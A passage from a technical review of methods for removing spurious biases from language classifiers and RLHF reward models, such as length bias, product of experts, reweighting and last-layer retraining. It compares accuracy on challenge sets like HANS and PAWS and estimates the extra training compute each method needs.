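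The chatbot first trained on the Alpaca instruction data wrote answers averaging 689 in length after training against an ordinary reward model, and 586 with the new one. The average fell much less for two other chatbots, from 503 to 485 and from 513 to 507. Human judges preferred the new Alpaca chatbot to the ordinary one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, though Shen and colleagues had only a limited number of answers judged.

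The correlation between length and reward fell by 16% to 24%, depending on the model (from 0.39 to 0.30 in the most biased one). Most of it remained, though some correlation would be expected if longer answers are sometimes better. The bias model probably learned more than length. At every model size Shen and colleagues tried, its accuracy at predicting human preferences was within a point of the main model's (66.7% against 67.5% at the largest size). Either length accounts for nearly everything both models learned, or the bias model also learned a good deal about quality.

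Later work has kept the auxiliary model but mostly stopped using a product of experts. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to predict the reward from the length of the answer. It trains the reward model to predict human preferences while directly penalising correlation between its scores and the small model's predictions, rather than relying on the small model to account for the bias, as a product of experts does. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps.

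*CoLD* (2025) uses the method closest to a product of experts, for models that score individual steps of a mathematical solution. It trains the scoring model and a length-bias estimator together and multiplies their outputs to predict whether a step is correct. It also adds penalties to increase the estimator's correlation with length and reduce the scoring model's. Unlike in a product of experts, the result isn't normalised. If the scoring model outputs 0.9 and the estimator 0.5, the result is 0.45, whereas a normalised product would stay at 0.9 because an estimator output of 0.5 favours neither outcome.

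*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for bias, but after training, by adjusting individual neurons of the reward model. One of its baselines estimates the effect of a bias by regression and subtracts it from the reward. This is much like the subtraction in the formula for $m^*$, except that the reward model has already learned the bias.

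Length bias has been hard to remove with any method. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation between length and reward of 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for its own method, the lowest of the methods tested.

Length is also only one bias among several. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) counts Shen and colleagues' product among the methods that generally handle a single bias, which someone has to identify first. Removing one bias at a time can backfire. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) found that a simple length penalty shortened a chatbot's answers, as intended, but also made the chatbot overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth attributes this to training pressure shifting from length to other features that correlate with it.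 A product of experts whose bias model captures only length leaves those features to the main model, so it could well have the same problem, although Lamparth didn't test one.

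## What the methods gain and lose in accuracy

On BERT-base, the model in most of the published experiments, two-stage debiasing usually raises accuracy on HANS by six or seven points and lowers it on MNLI by up to four. The table gives percentage accuracies from two papers whose bias models were trained without the cues being specified in advance. Utama and colleagues averaged five runs of each method, and Sanh and colleagues averaged six.

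| Source | Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 |
| Utama and colleagues | Reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 |
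| Sanh and colleagues | Product of experts | 81.4 | 68.8 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

(The 83.3% and 67.9% that Jeon and colleagues list for Sanh and colleagues' method belong to a version that mixes in some of the ordinary loss.)

The three methods that Utama and colleagues tested scored within a point of each other on HANS. They differed more on MNLI, where the product of experts lost 3.8 points and confidence regularization lost only 0.6. On FEVER, reweighting and confidence regularization raised ordinary accuracy, though the gains on the symmetric set were small.

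Results were worse on reading comprehension. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on passages with a misleading sentence added. The product of experts lowered the F1 score on ordinary passages from 88.7 to 83.1. Scores on the two misleading test sets barely changed, moving from 54.0 to 54.9 and from 58.8 to 58.4.

### Baselines that don't match

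The two papers' results on the symmetric set aren't comparable, because they seem to come from different versions of it. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary BERT at 55.1% on one version and 63.1% on the other, the same figures as the two baselines in the table above.

Mixed baselines also distort reported gains. Li and colleagues copy several HANS results from Utama and colleagues but compare them with a baseline of 62.4% instead of 61.5%, so the product of experts appears to gain 6.1 points instead of 7.0.

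Utama and colleagues' own table has a bigger mismatch. They compared their own baseline's symmetric-set accuracy of 63.1% with the 66.2% that *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* reported for a product of experts whose bias model reads only the claim. That is a gain of 3.1 points, but the baseline in the original paper was 56.5%, so the gain there was almost ten points. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from FEVER that an automatic bias model does as well as one built for a known bias.

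The comparison is more reliable on HANS, where the baselines differ by only about a point. Main models trained with a bias model built for the overlap cue scored 67.9% to 69.2% on HANS, and those trained with an automatic bias model scored 67.7% to 68.6%. On MNLI, the ranges were 82.9% to 84.5% with the known cue and 80.7% to 83.9% without it. For each of the three methods, not knowing the cue lowered MNLI accuracy by another 0.6 to 2.2 points and HANS accuracy by very little.

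### Gains and losses by label

Two large changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a HANS average. In Sanh and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the pairs that break the overlap rule, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs that follow it. Their text puts the gain at 24 points, but these figures make it almost 30.

Utama and colleagues further break down their results by how the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. Each cell shows accuracy on pairs that follow the overlap rule, then accuracy on pairs that break it.

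| Training | Words in any order | Unbroken run of words | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 / 51.8 | 99.5 / 7.4 | 99.4 / 14.5 |
| Reweighting | 81.3 / 73.3 | 94.7 / 34.5 | 92.8 / 42.3 |
| Product of experts | 77.0 / 73.6 | 92.1 / 42.2 | 89.3 / 49.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 81.8 / 78.2 | 93.7 / 31.7 | 95.1 / 31.5 |

When the words can come in any order, the product of experts gains 21.8 points on the pairs that break the rule but loses 19.0 on those that follow it, so average accuracy on this type only rises from 73.9% to 75.3%. The main model mostly answers "non-entailment" more often, without getting much better at detecting when word order matters. Confidence regularization does better, with an average of 80.0%.

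The improvement on the other two types is more convincing. For unbroken runs of words, the product of experts gains 34.8 points and loses 7.4, which raises the average from 53.5% to 67.2%. But every debiased model still misclassifies more than half of the rule-breaking pairs of these two types.

The accuracies on the six parts of HANS don't quite agree with the overall results. Each part has the same number of pairs, so the six accuracies should average to the overall figure. They do for ordinary training, but for the product of experts they average 70.7% instead of 68.5%, and for the other two methods the average is about a point too high. These discrepancies don't change the rough pattern.

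The choice of method matters much more on Quora Question Pairs. Utama and colleagues report a separate F1 score for each label, so readers can see a loss on duplicates even when the score on non-duplicates improves.

| Training | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting | 75.7 | 86.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
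| Product of experts | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 90.6 | 49.2 | 33.1 |

Reweighting gains 52.3 points on the PAWS non-duplicates and loses 5.0 on the PAWS duplicates. It also loses 12.2 points on ordinary duplicates, the largest loss on ordinary data in these experiments. A bias model built on word overlap led to a much smaller loss on ordinary duplicates (85.5% accuracy instead of 75.7%) but also a smaller gain on the PAWS non-duplicates (51.2% accuracy instead of 69.9%).

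The gain of 52.3 points corresponds to a rise in overall PAWS accuracy from roughly 37% to 61%, estimated from the two F1 scores. That is still below the 69% or so that a program would get by always answering "not a duplicate", since only about 31% of these pairs are duplicates. The highest PAWS accuracy in Li and colleagues' comparison, which includes several later methods, is 57.4%. Debiasing stops BERT from calling nearly every pair with the same words a duplicate, but BERT still doesn't reliably recognise the real duplicates among them.

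### Variation between runs

Two copies of BERT that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data can score very differently on HANS. Across Sanh and colleagues' six runs, the standard deviation of ordinary BERT's scores was 0.3 points on MNLI but 6.2 on the rule-breaking half of HANS. For the product of experts, the standard deviation was 5.9 points on that half and 8.1 on the other half.

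A gain of 30 points is well outside this range. The differences of a point or less between the three methods of Utama and colleagues are too small to be meaningful. They don't report standard deviations, so it's unclear whether even the gains of two or three points on the symmetric set are reliable. In Sanh and colleagues' results for that set, the standard deviation was 1.5 points for ordinary training and 3.3 for the product of experts.

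A replication by Mendelson and Belinkov found a smaller gain than Sanh and colleagues had reported with the same two networks. Mendelson and Belinkov rebuilt the main methods in one codebase and ran each five times. With TinyBERT as the bias model, a product of experts raised accuracy from 6.5% to 13.2% on sentence pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first but does not follow from it. Sanh and colleagues had reported a rise from 10.0% to 35.7%.

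Confidence regularization, with a bias model trained on a small sample, scored 53.2% on rule-breaking pairs with the words in any order, compared with 38.9% for ordinary training. The standard deviations were 14.2 and 18.8 points, so five runs are too few to tell whether the gain was due to chance. Mendelson and Belinkov also report that some methods, notably the product of experts, failed to converge with such a bias model, and they think the choice of bias model probably matters more for those methods.

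### Transfer to other datasets

A method that only teaches a model not to rely on word overlap could do well on HANS without improving on other datasets. Utama and colleagues therefore trained models on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested them on four other inference datasets without further tuning. They compared the automatic bias model with one built for the overlap cue.

| Test set | Ordinary accuracy | Change with overlap bias model | Change with automatic bias model |
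|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 |

The automatic version improves on all four, by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the overlap version. Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several biases at once makes a model more robust overall. That is plausible, but most of the average gain comes from SICK. The other three gains are half a point or less and are reported without standard deviations. The test also covers only the mildest of their three methods, so it does not show how well reweighting or a product of experts, which change the model more, would transfer.

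Sanh and colleagues tested a product of experts this way after training on SNLI, and the results were much more uneven. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on a dataset about the roles of participants in an event and by 4.4 on SciTail. It barely changed on two other datasets, and fell by 1.3 points on a fifth and by 6.1 on the GLUE diagnostic set. The average gain over the six was 0.3 points, even though the researchers selected their models on the development set of each dataset.

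The SNLI-trained model lost 3.1 points on "hard" examples, the ones that a classifier reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. The MNLI-trained model, despite its large gain on HANS, scored 76.5% on the hard MNLI examples, against 77.0% for ordinary training. This is surprising because TinyBERT clearly relies on cues in the hypothesis, as its accuracy drops from 66.9% on all of MNLI to 46.7% on the hard examples. A bias model can therefore pick up a cue without the main model improving on the examples where that cue fails.

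### Settings chosen on test data

Some published gains depend on choices that researchers made using the test data. Clark and colleagues used the test sets to choose the strength of their entropy penalty, and the figures for BiasEnsemble are the best test accuracy from each run. Such choices matter most when a method is sensitive to its settings, as Just Train Twice is on images.

The HANS gains probably don't come from such tuning alone. Utama and colleagues chose their settings from the training data, and their gains are about as large as those of the methods designed around the overlap cue. When Mendelson and Belinkov had no published settings to follow, they chose them by accuracy on ordinary validation data. On MNLI, every method they tested still gave higher accuracy on the rule-breaking pairs than ordinary training did.

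The choice of datasets is harder to correct for. Researchers have tested methods meant for unknown biases almost entirely on datasets with known biases, because only those have challenge sets. A method that picked up some other regularity in MNLI but didn't reduce reliance on word overlap would have looked like a failure and probably wouldn't have been published. Success on HANS therefore shows that a weak model can find a strong, well-known cue, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will find unknown biases in a new dataset.

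### Is the bias still in the model?

Challenge sets test only a model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal representations to test whether a cue is still present there. They probed for three cues: word overlap, whether the words of the hypothesis form an unbroken run in the premise, and whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negation words. Each probing dataset had equal numbers of pairs with and without the cue, so guessing would get half of them right.

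Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe with enough data may learn to find a cue that the representation barely encodes. They therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns. It trains on a small first portion of the data and then predicts the labels of the next portion, at a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits for each label, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the right answer. The probe then trains on everything so far and predicts the portion after that, until the data run out. The compression score compares the total cost, $L_{\text{online}}$, with the cost of guessing:

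$$C = \frac{|D| \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

$|D|$ is the number of pairs and $K$ is the number of labels, which is two here. Guessing takes one bit per pair, so a score of 3.2 means the probe uses about 0.31 bits per pair, and a score of 4.8 means it uses about 0.21.

The table gives some of the results for word overlap on MNLI, with accuracies in per cent. The last column is the main model's own accuracy on HANS pairs that break the word-overlap rule and whose second sentence uses words from the first in any order.

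| Main model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| BERT before training on MNLI | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Confidence regularization, small sample | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

All eight debiased models in this experiment had a higher compression score than the ordinary one, meaning the overlap cue was easier to extract from them. On SNLI, however, confidence regularization and one version of debiased focal loss lowered the overlap score from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, respectively, and both still improved results on HANS. For negation words on FEVER, the scores rose only slightly, from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31.

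Mendelson and Belinkov also argue that the better a method debiases the answers, the more accessible it makes the bias. The evidence for this is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that debiasing usually leaves the cue in place. Across seven combinations of cue and dataset, the correlation between the gain on the challenge set and the gain in compression ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, and was positive in six. But each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and with so few, none is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the table above, confidence regularization has one of the highest compression scores but the lowest HANS accuracy of the debiased models.

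The probe also doesn't show whether the main model uses the information the probe detects. A model may represent overlap without relying on it for its answers. Testing for reliance would require changing the cue inside the representation and checking whether the answer changes.

The higher scores could also mean that debiased models have richer representations in general. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this with nine probes for linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb and whether the subject is singular or plural. The debiased models' average scores were only slightly higher than the ordinary model's (2.52 against 2.38 for tense, 1.96 against 1.83 for subject number), and the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. The extra information is therefore largely about the cue.

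### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence is about BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, and researchers have been slow to move on from it. Li and colleagues still used it in 2025. Their method finds the words on which a first model relies most, masks them, and trains the main model to give similar predictions with and without them. It scored 84.5% on MNLI and 68.6% on HANS, keeping all of the ordinary accuracy and matching reweighting on the challenge set. They claim the best HANS result among the methods they compare, but they list another method at 68.7%. They leave large language models to future work. Mathew's 2026 experiment used an even smaller model than BERT.

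In April 2025, Sun, Ding and colleagues stated in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* that no training-based method existed for debiasing large language models automatically. Shen and colleagues had already trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters in a product of experts, but their method was not automatic, because they already knew that the bias was length.

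Sun and colleagues also train twice, but they change the data between the two runs instead of down-weighting examples. They fine-tune a language model and use an earlier method to identify the features it relies on. They then have the language model rewrite some examples until each answer appears about equally often with a given feature. For instance, if positive film reviews rarely contain a negation word, it rewords some of them to include one. Finally, they fine-tune the original model on the new data.

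The table gives their percentage accuracies, averaged over three runs, for two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 84.3 | 69.4 | 86.3 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewritten data | 83.8 | 72.3 | 85.7 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 76.2 | 65.5 | 87.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewritten data | 75.7 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 60.5 |

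With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama does about as well on HANS as the debiased versions of BERT, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. It also does far better than ordinary BERT on PAWS. Llama's greater size and additional pre-training seem to have given it much of the benefit that BERT got from debiasing, without the loss of accuracy on MNLI. But both models still got about a third of HANS wrong, so the problem remained at this size.

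These figures don't show how two-stage debiasing would work on such models. Sun and colleagues used only 10,000 MNLI pairs. The full dataset has 261 exceptions to the overlap rule in about 393,000 pairs, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about seven. A method that shifts weight from flagged examples to the exceptions would have had very few examples to shift it to. Sun and colleagues also report only overall HANS accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the two models fail because they still follow the overlap rule. Both models date from 2024, and their scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

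## What the two stages cost in training compute

Two-stage debiasing uses compute to train the bias model, score the training set with it, train the main model, and search for good settings. The compute for each step except the search is easy to estimate.

In a training step, a model runs forward to make a prediction and then backward to work out how its parameters should change. A common rule of thumb, assumed here, is that the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Scoring an example needs only the forward pass, so it costs a third of a training step. Suppose ordinary training makes $E$ passes over $N$ examples. The bias model trains on $n$ examples for $e$ epochs, scores $s$ examples, and needs $r$ times as much arithmetic per example as the main model. As a share of one ordinary training run, the extra cost is

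$$\frac{r\,\left(n e + s/3\right)}{N E}$$

MNLI has 392,702 training pairs. Sanh and colleagues train both of their models for three epochs, and an ordinary run of that length processes about 1.18 million examples. The percentages below are estimates from this formula, not measured times. They assume that all examples are equally long, that the main model trains for as many steps as it would without debiasing, and that the program stores the bias model's scores instead of recomputing them every epoch.

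### Small or briefly trained bias models

Utama and colleagues use a bias model as large as the main model but train it on only 2,000 examples for three epochs, which adds 0.5% to the main model's training compute. Scoring the other 390,702 examples adds another 11.1%, over twenty times as much as training the bias model.

The scoring share depends almost entirely on how long the main model trains. It is 11% for three epochs but 33% for one. Running the bias model again in every epoch would keep the share at 33%, however many epochs there were. Several main models can use the same scores. If five runs with different random seeds do so, the extra compute per run drops from 11.6% to 2.3%.

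TinyBERT takes even less compute, although it trains on the whole dataset. A transformer layer of width $h$ has about $12h^2$ weights. BERT-base has twelve layers of width 768, or about 85 million weights, while TinyBERT has two layers of width 128, or about 0.4 million. So $r$ is about 0.5%, and training and scoring together add about 0.5% to the compute of an ordinary run. Nearly all the rest of TinyBERT's 4 million parameters are word vectors, which the model looks up instead of multiplying. Counting them as if they took as much compute as other parameters would raise the estimate to about 4%.

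The running time will probably increase by more than 0.5%, because a very small network can't use a graphics processor's full capacity. Pre-training TinyBERT also took compute, but someone else has already done it. A team working in a language without a small pre-trained model would have to pre-train one or choose another bias model.

The criticism that two-stage debiasing takes too much training compute is weak for bias models of this kind. A larger bias model would take more compute without helping much. The 41-million-parameter network that ruined Sanh and colleagues' main model would add about 33% to training compute, assuming it has eight layers of width 512.

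### Full-size models trained on all the data

Training compute rises sharply when a second full-size model trains on the whole dataset. The table gives estimates for MNLI as percentages of the compute used in an ordinary three-epoch run.

| First stage | Extra training | Extra scoring | Total extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, all the data | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Full-size model, 2,000 examples | 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
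| 41-million-parameter model, all the data | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Two full-size networks side by side | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full-size model, all the data | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| Confidence regularization with a new teacher | 101 | 22 | 123 |

Learning from Failure trains two full-size networks at the same time. It needs no separate scoring, since both networks already make predictions for every batch, but it has to keep the gradients of both in memory. A bias model given only the hypothesis would take somewhat less compute than the 111% in the table, because its inputs are shorter.

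Confidence regularization takes the most training compute because it also requires a teacher. The teacher is an ordinary model, so anyone who has already trained one as a baseline can reuse it. The extra compute then falls to about 23%, which may be justified by the accuracy the method keeps on MNLI.

### Repeated examples in Just Train Twice

The second stage of Just Train Twice takes more compute than ordinary training, because every example the first model misclassified appears $\lambda$ times in each epoch. If those examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, a second-stage epoch is $1 + (\lambda - 1)\varepsilon$ times as long as an ordinary one.

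Liu and colleagues report the share of the worst group that ends up in the error set and the share of the error set that comes from the worst group. These two shares and the size of the group give $\varepsilon$. The last column of the table assumes that the second model and an ordinary one both train for the maximum number of epochs that Liu and colleagues allow.

| Dataset | Error set, share of data | $\lambda$ | Length of second-stage epoch | Epochs in each stage | Total cost, ordinary run = 1 |
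|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.4% | 100 | 6.3 | 60 + 300 | 6.5 |
| CelebA | 8.6% | 50 | 5.2 | 1 + 50 | 5.2 |
| MNLI | 30% | 6 | 2.5 | 2 + 5 | 3.0 |
| CivilComments | 11% | 6 | 1.6 | 2 + 5 | 2.0 |

In principle, a developer can avoid most of this extra compute by weighting the misclassified examples instead of copying them. The increase would then range from 3% on CelebA to 47% on the two text datasets. Training might go less smoothly, though, because an example with a weight of 100 causes one very large update instead of the many small ones that copies cause.

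In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) ran the method on five datasets with a single graphics processor and found that it took about three times as long as ordinary training on average. They say this is because the second stage has much more data and the first model, which is heavily regularized, converges slowly. The first model also has to train to convergence, even if the method ends up using an early checkpoint, because a developer can't otherwise tell when to stop it. The estimates in the table average about 4.2 times ordinary training, so the two comparisons probably don't count ordinary training in the same way.

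Correct-n-Contrast, a 2022 method that builds on Just Train Twice, took 6.5 times as long as ordinary training. Its second model learns similar representations for examples that share a label but received different predictions from the first model, and this objective is slow to optimize. Qiu and colleagues took the times for this method from its developers, so differences in hardware may affect the comparison.

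### Searching over settings

A search over settings can take far more compute than the final run. The amount depends mostly on whether a developer can judge each setting from the bias model alone or has to train a main model to test it.

Utama and colleagues choose the bias model's sample size and number of epochs using only that model's predictions, so they can compare settings without training the main model. They tried 20 combinations, and training all 20 bias models on MNLI would take about 6% of the compute of an ordinary training run.

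Scoring again takes the larger share of the compute. If each of the 20 models scored all the remaining data, the scoring would take as much compute as 2.2 ordinary runs. But a random 10,000 examples are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about a percentage point, and scoring only those would reduce the compute for the whole search to about 12% of an ordinary run.

Liu and colleagues choose settings for Just Train Twice by the final model's worst-group accuracy, so each setting they try requires a fully trained main model. On MNLI they considered two lengths for the first stage, three values of $\lambda$, and two optimizers for each stage. Trying every combination would mean training 24 main models and would take roughly as much compute as 55 ordinary training runs. Tuning ordinary training would mean trying only the two optimizers.

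In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) also criticize Just Train Twice for the training compute it uses, because it requires training many models across two phases. This criticism clearly holds even if a developer weights examples instead of copying them.

### Doing it in one stage

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, remove the separate first stage. Earlier researchers had trained a bias model and a main model jointly in a product of experts, but they built the bias model for a known cue. Ghaddar and colleagues instead find the cue with the main model's own lower layers, which mostly encode words and simple syntax.

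Their bias model is a small classifier on top of the third of BERT's twelve layers. It gives every token (a word or part of a word) an attention weight $a_i$, and these weights add up to one. It then averages the tokens' representations $h_i$ using these weights and predicts the label from the average:

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(W_a \tanh(W_e h_i)\big), \qquad p_b = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_y^{\top} \sum_i a_i h_i\Big)$$

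$W_e$, $W_a$ and $W_y$ are the classifier's own parameters. The bias model relies on tokens with high attention weights, such as "never". Before the fourth layer, the method adds random noise to each token's representation in proportion to $a_i$. This makes it harder for the rest of the main model to use the same tokens. At test time there is no noise and no bias model.

The two models also reweight each other's examples. The main model's weight for an example is

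$$w_m = \begin{cases} 1 - p_b & \text{if } p_b > 0.8 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ now stands for the bias model's probability for the correct label. An example with $p_b = 0.95$ gets a weight of 0.05, while one with $p_b = 0.75$ keeps its full weight. In the other direction, the bias model's weight for an example is the main model's probability for the correct label if that is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The bias model therefore learns mainly from easy examples early in training and gets the harder ones gradually.

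The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over six runs, for the full method and for versions that each lack one of its parts. Each cell gives accuracy on the ordinary data first, then on the challenge set.

| Training | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / symmetric set | QQP / PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 55.1 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 / 71.2 | 86.9 / 63.8 | 90.2 / 46.5 |
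| No noise | 83.7 / 68.6 | 85.5 / 61.6 | 90.4 / 42.4 |
| No reweighting of the main model | 84.0 / 62.8 | 85.1 / 57.4 | 91.0 / 36.7 |
| No reweighting of the bias model | 81.5 / 64.6 | 83.9 / 60.3 | 89.3 / 39.7 |

The method gains at least 8.7 points on every challenge set and loses at most 1.3 on the ordinary data. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts did worse on both MNLI and HANS. However, Ghaddar and colleagues report that a version of Utama and colleagues' reweighting scored 57.4% on PAWS, well above their own method's 46.5%, but only 85.2% on QQP.

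Most of the gain comes from down-weighting the main model's examples. Noise without this reweighting adds only 0.4 points on HANS, though it adds more on the other two challenge sets.

The last row shows the effect of a bias model that learns too much of the task. Without reweighting, its training accuracy on FEVER rises from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of training examples it gets right with high confidence rises from 16% to 28%. More of the training data then has less influence on the main model, which does worse on both test sets. One MNLI pair contrasts a man whose knees were bothering him with a man in tip-top condition. The pair contains no obvious cue, but the bias model gave the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77 without reweighting and 0 with it.

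Ghaddar and colleagues claim that the method does not affect overall training time, which is plausible because it adds few parameters. They count 0.5 million (the matrices in the formula come to nearly 0.6 million), or about 0.7% of the weights in BERT's layers, and the method should increase the arithmetic by about the same proportion.

The saving in compute over earlier methods is smaller than it looks, though. Ghaddar and colleagues compare their model's 0.5 million parameters with 110 million for a copy of the main model and 11 million for TinyBERT. But training a copy of the main model on 2,000 examples takes little compute, even with 110 million parameters. The TinyBERT figure also seems to be wrong. Two layers of width 128 plus word vectors for BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 come to roughly 4.4 million parameters, which matches the figure Sanh and colleagues give. Four layers of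 width 256 would come to about 11 million, so Ghaddar and colleagues may have had a larger model from the same family in mind.

By this arithmetic, their method takes about as much training compute as using TinyBERT. Its advantages are convenience and better accuracy on ordinary data. It also needs the search, since they chose its three settings on the challenge sets, which they admit isn't ideal. They tried layers 2 to 5, and thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 for one model and 0.5 to 0.7 for the other. In steps of 0.1, that makes 36 combinations, each needing a full training run. But one combination worked for all three tasks, and nearby settings did about as well.

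### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to save compute is to train one network normally and then retrain only its last layer, the linear classifier that turns the network's internal features into a prediction. This works if the network has learned the valid features but its last layer relies too much on the spurious ones.

Automatic feature reweighting, the method of Qiu and colleagues, works as follows:

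1. Train an ordinary model to convergence on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the other 20%, and store each example's features and the probability $\hat p_i$ that the model gives to its correct label.
3. Retrain the last layer on the stored features, giving more weight to examples with a low $\hat p_i$, and penalize large changes from the original layer.

The weights are

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

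where $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples with the same label, so that a rare label doesn't lose out. With $\gamma = 6$, an example the model gets confidently wrong has about 400 times the weight of one with the same label that it gets confidently right.

The ordinary model also serves as the bias model here, with no need to weaken it. It hasn't memorized the exceptions in the held-out 20%, so it still tends to get them wrong. However, holding out that data leaves the model fewer examples to learn features from.

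Qiu and colleagues measured an average overhead of 6%, including the time to compute the features. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of Just Train Twice, whose results they copied from earlier papers. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, both in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Last layer, automatic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 90.4 / 94.2 |
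| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 82.0 / 91.3 |
| MNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 73.4 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 68.7 / 89.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4 / 95.3 | 52.3 / 64.2 | 56.0 / 70.1 |

The differences in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments are too small to matter much, but the method that uses less compute is at least not worse overall. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues searched over 165 combinations of 33 values of $\gamma$ and five penalty strengths. Retraining the last layer takes less than a minute, so the whole search would take under three hours, whereas the same search with Just Train Twice would require training 165 new main models.

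Correct-n-Contrast still does much better on CelebA, with 88.8% on the worst group. The ordinary model does poorly on both blond women and blond men, and because there are far more blond women, they get most of the weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the first model's predictions and the labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Retraining the last layer reached 86% when group labels were used to balance the groups. The extra compute of a more complicated method can therefore improve worst-group accuracy.

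Nguyen and colleagues retrain the last layer with group labels, using half of the labelled validation set for retraining and the other half to choose the model. They reached 90.9% on the worst Waterbirds group and 77.4% on the worst MNLI group. This is a less even contest with Just Train Twice, which uses those labels only to choose settings. (Their table also gives Just Train Twice 88.1% on the worst CelebA group, which must be a misprint for 81.1%, since its average accuracy there is 88.0%.)

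In their experiments, the second stage, which takes little compute, worked best when it used data new to the network and retrained only the last layer. When they retrained the last layer on examples the network had already learned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.2%, compared with 89.6% when they held out 30% of the training data for this step. With the same kind of split, retraining all the layers gave 79.8%, compared with 90.2% for the last layer alone.

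The training loss also matters. Zhang and Ré (2022) argue in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* that retraining whole models can take prohibitive amounts of compute at the scale of CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with text, so they worked only with CLIP's stored features. Without any training on CelebA, CLIP classified 74.0% of the worst group correctly. A linear classifier trained on its features with the ordinary loss scored 11.9% on that group, because it had learned the cue from the training data.

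Zhang and Ré train an adapter, a small network that transforms CLIP's features, to bring together examples of the same class that CLIP represents very differently. Across nine benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56 points over CLIP without further training. The adapters had 0.1% to 0.3% as many parameters as CLIP.

### Where the cost criticism holds

The extra training compute is a good reason to avoid Just Train Twice with copied examples, or any method that trains a second full-size network on all the data when no ordinary model is available for reuse. A bias model that is small or sees only a few thousand examples adds too little compute to be worth avoiding on those grounds. With such a model, the hyperparameter search is a bigger concern, especially if each setting requires training a new main model.

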